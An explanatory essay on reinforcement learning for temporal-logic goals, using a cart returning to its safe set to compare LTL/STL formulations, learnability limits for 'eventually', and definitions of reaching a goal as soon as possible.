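# Learning policies that meet a temporal-logic goal as soon as possible

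## Policies, traces and goals written in temporal logic

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system should behave over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Engineers combine the two when they want a learned controller to meet a goal they can write down exactly, such as "return to the safe region and never touch the obstacle". A formula for such a goal may set no limit on how long the controller takes. Because delay matters for many machines, engineers may also want the controller to meet its formula as soon as possible, which can mean more than one thing.

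### A cart outside its safe set

In this example, a cart on a factory floor has rolled out of the marked area where it is supposed to stay, its safe set. The episode, meaning one attempt from start to cut-off, lasts 30 steps. Two routes lead back. The short one takes 5 steps and works with probability p; if it fails, the cart gets stuck for good. The long one takes 15 steps and always works. Once back inside, the cart can stay there. The floor also has an obstacle, well clear of both routes.

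It matters whether the cart is back at step 5 or step 15 because every step outside the safe set exposes it to whatever the designers were worried about. In *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) motivate their work with cars, robots, power grids and medical devices that end up in an undesirable state, perhaps after an attack, and need to be steered back to a predefined set of safe states in the shortest time. They call this recovery.

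The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, write as a tuple (S, A, P, μ, r, γ). For the cart, the set of states S contains every position on the floor plus "stuck", and the set of actions A contains the motor commands. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. At one point on the short route, the cart gets stuck with probability 1 − p, and from "stuck" every action leads back to "stuck". The distribution μ describes where the cart starts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the cart got there. The learner doesn't know P and has to learn about it by driving the cart.

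A policy π is the rule by which the controller picks an action: it maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Only two policies matter much for the cart, "always take the short route" and "always take the long route", though a policy could also toss a coin at the start. Running a policy produces a trace, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s₃₀. (Some papers, *DeepLTL* among them, reserve "trace" for a sequence of labels that records which basic facts hold at each step, such as "safe" or "obstacle". A labelling function turns states into labels.)

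That leaves r and γ. The reward r assigns a number to each step, and the return adds these numbers up over the trace:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Suppose the cart receives a reward of 1 at the step when it enters the safe set and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.95. A successful run has a return of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 on the short route and 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.463 on the long route, while a failed run has a return of 0. Standard reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which for the short route is 0.774p.

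### Writing the goal down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) dates from work by Pnueli in 1977, according to Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. It starts from atomic propositions, facts that are true or false in a state, and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Then it adds operators about time:

- F φ, "eventually φ", holds at a step if φ holds at that step or at some later one.
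- G φ, "always φ", holds if φ holds at that step and at every later one.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that.

"Until" (U) is the basic operator. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ fails at no later step.

The cart's goal, to return to the safe set and never touch the obstacle, becomes

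F safe ∧ G ¬obstacle.

This is a reach-avoid task, in which the cart must reach a target set without touching an unsafe set. The formula ¬obstacle U safe is slightly weaker because it forbids the obstacle only until the cart arrives, so it still holds if the cart hits the obstacle afterwards. The order of nested operators also matters. F G safe means that the cart stays inside from some step onward, while G F safe allows it to leave any number of times, provided it always comes back.

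LTL formulas are normally defined on infinite traces, but the cart has only 30 steps. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) handles finite trajectories with a truncated version of LTL, in which "always" and "eventually" range over the trajectory's steps.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which the survey by Manganaris and colleagues credits to Maler and Nickovic in 2004, makes two additions. Its basic facts are inequalities about real-valued signals, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. Let d be the cart's distance in metres from the centre of the safe set and o its distance from the centre of the obstacle. Say the cart is safe when d ≤ 2 and clear of the obstacle when o ≥ 1. The same goal in STL is

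F[0,30] (d ≤ 2) ∧ G[0,30] (o ≥ 1).

Change the first interval to [0,10] and no run on the long route can satisfy the formula.

Li and colleagues object to having to supply these intervals. Their example is a robot learning to put a beer in the fridge. Nobody has a strict requirement for how long opening the door should take, and a badly chosen bound can make the task impossible for a robot whose hardware could otherwise do it. The objection applies to versions of STL in which every interval has to be finite. The version in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) allows an infinite endpoint, and an operator written without an interval gets [0, ∞). Users then don't have to guess a bound, but without one the formula doesn't limit the wait.

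### Scoring a trace

Because STL works with numbers, it can also score a trace. The robustness score ρ, also called "quantitative semantics", is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it, and its size is the margin. A score of exactly zero does not show whether the trace satisfies the formula, because negating the formula flips the sign of the score, which leaves zero unchanged.

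The rules are short. For a threshold, the score is the distance to the threshold: f(x) ≥ c scores f(x) − c, and f(x) ≤ c scores c − f(x), the two cases that *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out. For the rest, in the notation of Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*:

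- φ ∧ ψ scores min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)).
- F[a,b] φ at step t scores the maximum of ρ(φ) over the steps from t + a to t + b.
- G[a,b] φ at step t scores the minimum of ρ(φ) over the same steps.

Here are five readings from a successful run on the short route, with invented distances:

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d (metres) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| score of d ≤ 2 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
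| o (metres) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| score of o ≥ 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Over these five steps, "eventually safe" scores 1, the largest number in its row. "Always safe" would score the smallest, −4, because the cart was 4 metres outside the safe region at step 2. "Always clear of the obstacle" scores 2, set at step 3 when the cart passes closest to the obstacle. The whole goal, eventually safe and always clear, scores min(1, 2) = 1, so it would still hold if every distance in the table were off by less than a metre.

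A score like this is useful as a reward because it can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when every attempt fails. One drawback is that the minimum can compare unrelated quantities, such as metres and degrees. Li and colleagues had this problem with a robot placing bread in a toaster, so they rescaled the gripper's scores to match the others so that learning would treat all parts of the formula equally.

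Averaging scores is a worse problem, because a policy that usually fails can still have the higher mean. One policy might score 5 in three runs out of ten and −1 in the other seven, while another scores 0.5 every time. The first has a mean of 0.8 against 0.5, but it fails 70% of the time. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the satisfaction probability rather than the expected score. The satisfaction probability is the probability that a trace of the policy satisfies the formula. In the two-route example, it is p for the short route and 1 for the long one.

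The score also depends on history. If the cart is now at the same spot outside the safe set in two runs, but hit the obstacle earlier in one of them, only the other run can still satisfy the goal. Rewarding the two runs differently in the same current state breaks the Markov property, on which most learning algorithms rely. Adding all earlier states to the current one would restore this property, but Bozkurt and colleagues point out that the enlarged state becomes unmanageable for long tasks.

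An automaton is a more compact memory. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them at each step according to the labels that are true in the system's current state. The cart's goal needs only three: q₀ for "not back yet, no contact", q₁ for "has been back, no contact" and q₂ for "has touched the obstacle". The automaton starts in q₀, moves to q₁ when "safe" becomes true, and moves from either state to q₂ if "obstacle" becomes true. It never leaves q₂. The accepting state, which signals success, is q₁. Under the common Büchi rule for infinite traces, the automaton accepts a trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, which here means staying in q₁ forever. Pairing the cart's state s with the automaton's state q gives a new Markov decision process, the product, in which the pair (s, q) contains everything a policy needs. Jackermeier and Abate note that a program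 doesn't have to build the full product and can just update q as the cart moves.

### How learning from formulas arose, and what current methods do

Early work on controllers for temporal-logic goals assumed that the engineer knew the transition probabilities or estimated them first. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, describe the typical method, which translates the formula into an automaton, forms its product with the model, and computes a policy by dynamic programming. Their own method needs no model. It gives rewards according to the automaton's accepting condition and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find a policy. For systems with finitely many states, they prove that maximising this reward is equivalent, in the limit, to maximising the satisfaction probability. For continuous states, they have no such proof and rely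 on experiments.

In 2017, Li and colleagues instead used the robustness score itself as the reward, given once at the end of an episode. In simulation, a three-jointed arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. Training with the score worked as well as training with a carefully tuned distance-based reward on this task, and clearly better on a harder one with three goals in a fixed order. They compared the policies by robustness score, which favours the policy trained on it. They defend this choice by arguing that the values of the other rewards depend on their coefficients and so have no fixed meaning, whereas a positive robustness score guarantees that the arm did the task.

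Automata are still the dominant approach. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) use each automaton state to determine the conditions that must hold to avoid failure and the subgoals that allow progress. For the cart in q₀, these would be "no obstacle" and "reach the safe set". Because the reward is very sparse (1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere), the method also relabels failed attempts as attempts at whatever they reached. A second learned function predicts the worst future safety value, and the policy chooses only among actions for which that prediction exceeds a limit. Manganaris et al. tested the learned policy on a real robot arm in a cluttered cabinet.

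For STL, Bozkurt and colleagues use automata with a clock, so the memory tracks both elapsed time and progress. Jagabathula and colleagues use no automaton. They start from a "tube", a region of the state space that moves over time, built so that any trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. The reward is how far inside the tube the system is, and the policy receives the current time as an extra input. This is simple and needs no history, but whoever builds the tube decides in advance when the system should be where. If the tube brings the cart home at step 20, arriving at step 10 doesn't increase the reward and may reduce it.

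In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) want to avoid translating the formula into an automaton, whose size in the worst case grows double-exponentially with the number of atomic propositions. They train a network to predict whether an unfinished trajectory will satisfy the formula, and feed the network's internal features to the policy in place of the automaton state. Their proof assumes that different automaton states give noticeably different chances of success. This assumption seems shaky early in training. If the cart never gets back, its chance of success is zero whether or not it has touched the obstacle, so the predictor cannot distinguish the two cases.

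*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared policies learned by five methods from 2021 to 2025 and reported success rate and number of steps separately. In a grid world, on formulas of the kind seen in training, LTL2Action took the fewest steps, about 6.5 on average, but had the lowest success rate, 59%. GenZ-LTL took about 6.8 steps and succeeded 98% of the time. On reach-avoid formulas, all five methods took more steps than the optimal path. The step counts cover only successful runs, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge by treating them as a secondary measure. In the cart example, the same measure would give the short route 5 steps for any p above zero, even if the cart got stuck in nine attempts out of ten.

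## What "eventually" guarantees and what it leaves open

A cart satisfies F safe whether it returns to its safe set at step 5 or step 29. Without the 30-step cut-off, it could return after a year and still satisfy the formula. "Eventually" then excludes only traces on which the cart never returns, and no finite period of observation can establish that it never will.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists ran into this problem with ordinary programs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties a programmer might want to prove into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, for instance that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the program stops at all. (This use of "safety" has nothing to do with the cart's safe set. "The cart gets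 back to its safe set" is a liveness property.)

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition of liveness alongside one of safety. In the paper, a property is a set of infinite sequences of states, and a sequence satisfies the property if it belongs to the set.

- P is a safety property if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
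- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

G ¬obstacle is a safety property because once the cart hits the obstacle, the formula is false whatever happens next. No finite trace can prove it true, since the cart could still hit the obstacle later. F safe is a liveness property because any finite trace, however long it has stayed outside the safe set, can be extended with a step inside it, which makes the formula true. A finite trace can therefore prove "eventually" true but never false, so no delay counts as a violation.

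Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples is the "until" operator. The formula ¬obstacle U safe splits into "the cart does not hit the obstacle before it gets back", a safety property, and "the cart eventually gets back", a liveness property.

These definitions cover all sequences of states, including ones the system could never produce. Even if a cart is permanently stuck, they still allow a continuation in which it reaches home. An engineer who knows that "stuck" is permanent can conclude that the run has failed, but that knowledge comes from the transition probabilities, not from the formula, and a learner starts without it.

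Adding a deadline turns "eventually" from a liveness property into a safety property. F[0,10] safe is a safety property because a trace that stays outside the safe region from step 0 through step 10 has violated it, whatever comes next. It can't also be a liveness property because, as Alpern and Schneider point out, the only property of both types is the trivial one that every sequence satisfies. The same change happens when someone trains on 30-step episodes and reads "eventually" as "at some step of the episode". The formula still has no number in it, but it now means F[0,30] safe, so an episode length chosen for convenience in training also sets a deadline.

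### Putting it off

Suppose the cart is at the very edge of its safe set and has two actions. "Go" always takes it inside on the next step, and "Wait" leaves it where it is. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses a system of this shape, with one state that the system can stay in or leave and a second that it can never leave. Let πₙ be the policy that waits n steps and then goes. Under πₙ the cart gets inside at step n + 1, so every one of these policies, including the one that waits a million steps, has a satisfaction probability of 1.

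For any number k, every policy with n ≥ k waits for the first k steps. As n grows, the policies therefore converge, step by step, to the policy that always waits. That policy satisfies the goal with probability 0, although every policy in the sequence satisfies it with probability 1.

Alpern and Schneider's topology explains the jump. Two sequences of states are close if they share a long beginning, and the safety properties are the closed sets, which contain every limit of their sequences. "Eventually safe" is not closed, so a limit can fall outside it. With a deadline of 10 steps, there is no jump at the limit. The policies π₀ to π₉ meet the deadline, while π₁₀, all later policies and the limit miss it.

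Suppose a method scores each action by the best satisfaction probability still achievable after it. "Go" and "wait" both score 1, because the cart can always go on the next step. A controller that always breaks the tie in favour of "wait" never arrives, even though every action it takes has the highest possible score.

A related fault can appear in the calculation of the scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states that lead only to each other, neither of them a target. The calculation starts with an upper bound of 1 on each state's chance of success, then updates each bound from the other. Both stay at 1 forever, though the true chance is 0. The paper fixes this by merging such a loop into a single state and setting the value of staying in it to 0. For the cart at the edge, "wait" then has a value of 0, and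 "go" is clearly better. This rules out waiting forever, but the satisfaction probability is still the same whether the cart goes now or after a million steps.

### Certain to arrive, with an infinite average wait

Delay can occur even without a bad choice. Suppose the cart is on an endless straight track, one metre from the safe set, and at each step its faulty motor moves it one metre closer or further away with equal probability. The cart's position then follows a symmetric random walk.

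Let h be the probability that the cart ever ends up one metre closer than it is now. Half the time, the first step does it. Otherwise the cart is two metres short and has to gain one metre twice, which has probability h². So

h = ½ + ½h²,

which rearranges to (h − 1)² = 0. The only solution is h = 1, so the cart reaches the safe set with probability 1.

Let m be the average number of steps it takes to gain one metre. The cart always uses one step, and half the time it then has two metres to gain, which takes 2m steps on average:

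m = 1 + ½ × 2m = 1 + m.

No finite number satisfies this equation. The average wait is infinite.

Individual runs look less alarming than that. Half of them arrive on the first step. About 14% are still outside after 30 steps, 8% after 100, 0.8% after 10,000 and 0.08% after a million, so waiting a hundred times longer only cuts the number of unfinished runs to a tenth. Any measured average would depend mostly on when the measuring stopped. If unfinished runs count as lasting until the cut-off, the average is 15 steps with a cut-off of 100, about 159 with 10,000, and about 1,595 with a million.

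The endless track is essential here. In a system with finitely many states, a fixed policy (one that depends only on the current state) always has a finite average time if it succeeds with probability 1. Let n be the number of states and p_min the smallest probability of any move that can occur under the policy. From every state the system can get into before it arrives, some path must lead to the target, or success would not be certain. The shortest such path visits no state twice, so it takes fewer than n steps, and the system follows it with probability at least p_min to the power n. Every block of n steps therefore has at least that chance of ending the wait, which gives

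average time ≤ n / (p_min)ⁿ.

With 10 states and a smallest probability of 0.5, the bound is 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 steps.

The bound is loose, but the expected time can still grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, a cart might need nine good pushes in a row to get up a ramp, where each push works with probability 0.5 and a failed push sends the cart back to the bottom. This cart has ten states, including the top, and takes 1,022 steps on average. With twenty states and nineteen pushes, the average is 1,048,574 steps. At one step per second, those averages are about 17 minutes and 12 days, yet both carts satisfy "eventually" with probability 1.

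The bound can fail for a policy with unlimited memory, even in the tiny system with "go" and "wait". Suppose the policy draws a number n at the start, with probability 1/(n(n + 1)) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then waits n steps and goes. It always reaches the goal, but its average wait is ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which is infinite.

For fixed policies, the guarantee of a finite wait is useful, but deriving a numerical bound from it requires knowing p_min. If the cart's only way home opens with probability one in a million at each step, the average wait is a million steps.

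### What a learner can promise

A learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. The usual standard for what it must guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After some number N of samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose value is within ε of the best one. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for ordinary discounted rewards.

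Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a bounded number of samples only for LTL formulas that are always decided within some fixed number of steps, such as "safe for the next two steps". No algorithm can do so for "eventually", "always", or any formula built from them that needs an unlimited horizon. At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same conclusion for the two basic cases, reaching a target and staying safe.

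The cart can illustrate the counterexample in Yang and colleagues' paper. Suppose it is outside its safe set, in front of two buttons that look alike. Each press of one button returns it to the safe set with a tiny probability θ, and each press of the other jams it permanently with the same probability. Otherwise, a press does nothing. A policy that always presses the correct button succeeds with probability 1, however small θ is, while one that always presses the wrong button has a satisfaction probability of 0. Choosing between them by coin toss gives ½, so if the user asks for a tolerance below ½, no single policy works for both arrangements of the buttons, and the learner has to find out which button is which.

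It can try them out, but N trial presses all do nothing with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. After 1,000 presses that probability is 37% if θ is 0.001 and 99.9% if θ is one in a million. A learner that has seen nothing happen can only guess. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − θ).

For a failure rate of 10%, that means at least 16 samples when θ is 0.1, 1,609 when θ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when θ is one in a million. For any N the learner fixes in advance, some θ is so small that N samples aren't enough. Bansal, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explains more generally that a learner will very probably still see identical transitions after a slight change to the system, so it can't tell from its samples which policy is near-optimal.

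The trouble comes from the unlimited time. If the cart gets only 30 presses and θ is one in a million, the right button brings it home with probability of about 0.00003 and the wrong one with probability 0, so a wrong guess makes almost no difference. If θ is large enough to matter within 30 presses, a moderate number of trials will reveal it. But "eventually" sets no time limit, which turns a one-in-a-million chance per step into a certainty, so the choice of policy can depend on a probability too small for any practical test to detect. The running example is learnable because its episodes last 30 steps, but its guarantee therefore covers only getting back within those 30 steps.

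Yang and colleagues extend the argument from two buttons to all unlimited-horizon formulas by using the pattern of the postponement example. The trace that stays outside forever violates F safe, but after any number of steps it could still have turned into a satisfying trace. They show that every formula outside the learnable class has either a trace like this or the reverse, a satisfying trace that could still turn into one that violates the formula after any number of steps. They then use that trace to build two systems in which the right action differs.

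They also ran existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with θ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each θ, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 towards 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of θ needed more samples. A user who doesn't know θ therefore can't tell from the number of samples how likely the learned policy is to be near-optimal.

The theorem doesn't affect proofs of convergence in the limit, like the one by Hasanbeig and colleagues for finite systems, because these don't guarantee a result after any particular number of samples. It also doesn't apply when the user knows something about the system. For example, if θ is known to be at least 0.01, the probability that 500 presses of one button all fail is below 1%.

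Palasamudram and colleagues build on that last point with an algorithm that runs in stages. In stage k it assumes that no transition probability is smaller than 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the tolerance and the failure rate to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the assumption is correct and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, so any near-optimal policy must be optimal. Because the failure rates of all the stages add up to a finite number, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

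For the two routes with p = 0.99, the smallest probability and the gap between the routes are both 0.01, so the guarantee takes hold at stage 7, when 1/2⁷ (about 0.008) falls below 0.01. Working out that stage requires knowing p, and the algorithm's output doesn't mark it. In tests on nine benchmark problems, the learned policies settled at stage 2 in the median case. On the one problem described in detail, the upper and lower bounds on the policy's value only began to converge around stage 16, long after the policy had become good.

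"Optimal" here still refers only to the probability of ever reaching the goal. If the short route were also certain to work, both routes would be optimal, and an algorithm that always returned the long 15-step route would still meet its guarantee.

Yang and colleagues list other ways around their theorem. One is to choose a goal whose outcome is decided within a fixed number of steps. Another is to have the algorithm do its best and report the tolerance it achieved, though this may be 1, which guarantees nothing. A third is to change the logic, for example by discounting its operators so that the distant future hardly counts.

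### When the delay costs nothing, and when it does

For some goals, the missing time limit is an advantage. If the factory is closed overnight and the cart only has to be in its marked area by morning, it doesn't matter whether the trip takes 5 steps or 15. In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) start from the observation that the best way to satisfy a formula may have nothing to do with how long it takes, and they design their reward so that the time between visits to accepting states does not reduce it.

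A time limit can also make the outcome worse if nobody needs the cart by then. A limit of 10 steps rules out the long route, so a learner that maximises the probability of satisfaction will choose the short one. If the short route works 70% of the time, three carts in ten get stuck permanently, when the long route would have brought all of them home five steps after the limit.

Another argument comes from how liveness is proved. Alpern and Schneider note that such a proof rests on a well-foundedness argument, which roughly means that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For the cart, the quantity could be the number of floor squares left on its route. This proof doesn't depend on the cart's speed, so it would still hold if the motor were slower, whereas a proof that the cart arrives within 15 steps would not.

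All of this assumes that waiting does no harm. If every step outside the safe set does harm, F safe is the wrong goal on its own, even with a satisfaction probability of 1. At one unit of harm per step, the long route does 15 units and the cart on the ramp does 1,022 on average. The cart with the faulty motor does infinite harm on average, although it is certain to get back. The designer has to add something that counts steps, either a deadline if the harm comes all at once, say because the battery dies at step 20, or a penalty for each step outside the safe set if the harm builds up.

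With a penalty per step, the designer must also decide how to score failed runs, because a stuck cart keeps doing harm. Its penalty within the episode is 30 units, but on the factory floor the harm builds up until somebody fetches the cart, and neither the formula nor the training data includes that amount.

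## What "as soon as possible" can mean

Any measure of speed starts from a count of steps. For the cart, let the satisfaction time T be the first step at which it is inside its safe set without having touched the obstacle, or ∞ if that never happens. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same quantity in their 2023 paper, the first step at which a trace satisfies the property. Here the property has to be "safe" rather than F safe ("eventually safe"), because F safe is already true at step 0 of any trace that reaches the safe set later, so its satisfaction time would be 0 on both routes.

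A policy can produce many traces, so its T is a random number that may be infinite. Calling one policy faster than another means comparing two such random numbers, and there are at least five reasonable ways to do that.

### The shortest trace

If every action has exactly one outcome and the policy never tosses a coin, the policy produces one trace from each starting state. T is then an ordinary number, and a policy π* is fastest if

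T(π*, s₀) ≤ T(π, s₀) for every policy π and every starting state s₀.

In 2024, Liu, Lu and colleagues adopted this definition in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*. When there is an unsafe set, they consider only policies that stay out of it.

The definition applies to the cart only if p = 1, in which case the short route is better because it takes 5 steps rather than 15. If p is below 1, the short route has two possible traces, and the inequality doesn't specify which one to use. Judging each route by its best possible trace would favour the short route even if it worked only one time in a million.

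### The least expected time

Once chance is involved, the obvious replacement is the average. The best policy is the one that minimises E[T].

This is the stochastic shortest path problem, named by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991). It already had three other names, including "problem of pursuit", which came from Eaton and Zadeh, who first formulated it to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. The 1991 version gives every step a cost, which may be negative. If each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1, the total cost equals T.

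Let J(s) be the least expected number of steps from state s. It is 0 inside the safe set, and elsewhere it satisfies Bellman's equation:

J(s) = min over actions a of [1 + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy "proper" if it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. They assume that at least one fixed policy is proper and that every improper one has an infinite expected cost from some state. For a system with finitely many states and actions, they then prove that the equation has exactly one solution, that repeated substitution converges to it from any initial guess, and that some fixed policy is optimal.

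For infinite state spaces, *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) uses a stricter definition, under which a proper policy must finish in a finite expected number of steps. The cart with the faulty motor on the endless track is certain to get home, but it fails this condition because its expected number of steps is infinite.

On the long route, the expected time remaining falls from 15 at the start to 1 just outside the safe set. In the state "stuck", the equation reads J = 1 + J, which no finite number satisfies. The short route therefore has

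E[T] = 5p + ∞ × (1 − p) = ∞

for every p below 1. The long route is better by this definition even if the short one works 999,999 times in a million. At p = 1 the answer flips.

Strictly speaking, the 1991 theory doesn't cover the cart, because "stuck" is a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, extends the theory to systems with dead ends, provided there is a known starting state from which some policy is certain to reach the goal. During the calculation, the estimated costs of dead ends keep growing, so the actions that lead to them are eventually no longer chosen.

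An average can also hide a wide spread of outcomes, even when every run succeeds. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of an employee who can cycle to work in 45 minutes or drive there in 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic makes the drive take 71. Driving has the lowest expected time, but it is a poor choice if a 71-minute journey is unacceptable. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) proposes minimising the conditional value-at-risk instead, which is roughly the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the short route this value is also infinite, because the worst outcomes include the stuck runs.

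### The least expected time given success

One way to get rid of the infinity is to average only over the runs that succeed, and so to minimise

E[T | T < ∞].

This is 5 for the short route and 15 for the long one. The short route wins for any p above zero.

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies averages of this kind for systems in which success may not be certain. It looks for the largest average rather than the smallest, such as the longest expected running time of a program, given that it terminates. These averages are informative, but minimizing one is a strange way to train a controller, because a policy can lower its average by making its slow runs fail.

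Suppose the cart takes a route that forks at random. Half the time it gets home at step 5, and half the time it ends up on a slow branch and gets home at step 25. Its average arrival time, given that it gets home, is 15. If the policy drives the cart into a ditch whenever it ends up on the slow branch, that average drops to 5 and the satisfaction probability drops from 1 to ½.

Whether the ditch lowers the average depends on the other branch. If that one took 29 steps instead of 5, finishing the slow branch would lower the average from 29 to 27. So the best action on one branch depends on the length of a branch the cart can no longer reach. Bellman's equation can't account for this because it includes only what can happen from the current state onward. Baier and colleagues found the same dependence in the maximising problem, along with cases in which the best policy depends on how many times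 a state has been visited.

### The best chance by every deadline

For a single deadline n, the natural measure is P(T ≤ n), the probability of being home by step n. Randour and colleagues maximise it by adding the time used so far to the state, since the best action may depend on how much time is left. If the employee in their example wants to be at work within 40 minutes, the train is the best choice, and the bicycle always takes too long. The train gets there in 37 minutes nine times out of ten. After a first delay, waiting 3 more minutes is enough nine times out of ten, so the total chance of arriving on time is 99%.

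A stricter definition asks for one policy π* that is at least as good at all deadlines:

P(T ≤ n under π*) ≥ P(T ≤ n under π) for every policy π and every n.

Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. A policy that meets it is as fast as anyone could want. If harm never shrinks as T grows, no other policy has a lower expected harm. For the expected time, this follows from writing the average as a sum,

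E[T] = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …,

in which π* makes every term as small as it can be. Letting n grow shows that π* also has the highest satisfaction probability. It need not have the least time given success, because it has no reason to drive slow runs into a ditch.

The difficulty is that such a policy often doesn't exist. For the cart, the probabilities of being home are:

| By step | 4 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
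| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route | 0 | p | p | p | p |
| Long route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the short route gives the cart a better chance of being home by step 12 but a worse chance of being home by step 20. Choosing a route at random doesn't help. If the cart takes the short route with probability q, it is home by step 12 with probability qp, which is highest at q = 1, and by step 20 with probability 1 − q(1 − p), which is highest at q = 0. The employee has the same problem, because the train is more likely to have arrived by 40 minutes, but only the bicycle is certain to have arrived by 45.

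The ranking of learned policies can also change with the deadline. In one 2023 test by Liu and colleagues, the controller had to turn a motor to a target angle while avoiding an unsafe region. A policy trained on a distance-based reward reached the target within 15 steps in 87.0% of runs, compared with 84.9% for their own method. Within 30 steps, their method led by 97.8% to 95.3%. The gap at 15 steps is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 1,000 runs, but when results reverse like this, neither policy is faster at every deadline.

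### The safest policy first, the shortest time second

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) puts satisfaction probability before speed. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability P(T < ∞), it selects one that minimises E[T | T < ∞]. This criterion selects the long route whenever p < 1, and the short route when p = 1, because the two routes then have the same satisfaction probability. A policy can no longer gain by abandoning its slow runs, because that would lower its satisfaction probability and rule it out.

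The calculation has two stages. Let P*(s) be the highest probability of success from state s. It is 1 in the safe set, and elsewhere

P*(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) P*(s′).

The second stage keeps only the actions that achieve this maximum and finds the least time C*(s) among them:

C*(s) = min over those actions of Σ [P(s′ | s, a) P*(s′) / P*(s)] × [1 + C*(s′)].

The fraction in the first bracket is the probability of moving to s′, given that the run eventually succeeds. Kolobov and colleagues derive the same equation by building a modified system with these transition probabilities and no dead ends. The second stage then becomes an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

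This also breaks the tie between "go" and "wait" for the cart at the edge of its safe set. "Go" takes 1 step and "wait" takes 1 step plus any steps needed afterwards, so waiting is never faster. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the method works in general if every step outside the goal has a positive cost.

The safest-first rule and minimizing expected time lead to the same choice when some policy is certain to succeed, but they can lead to different choices when every policy might fail. The last column below shows the example changed so that the long route also gets stuck, one time in a hundred.

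| Definition | p = 1, long route certain | p = 0.9, long route certain | p = 0.9, long route works 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest trace | short | does not apply | does not apply |
| Least expected time | short | long | both infinite |
| Least time given success | short | short | short |
| Best chance by every deadline | short | neither | neither |
| Safest first, then shortest | short | long | long |

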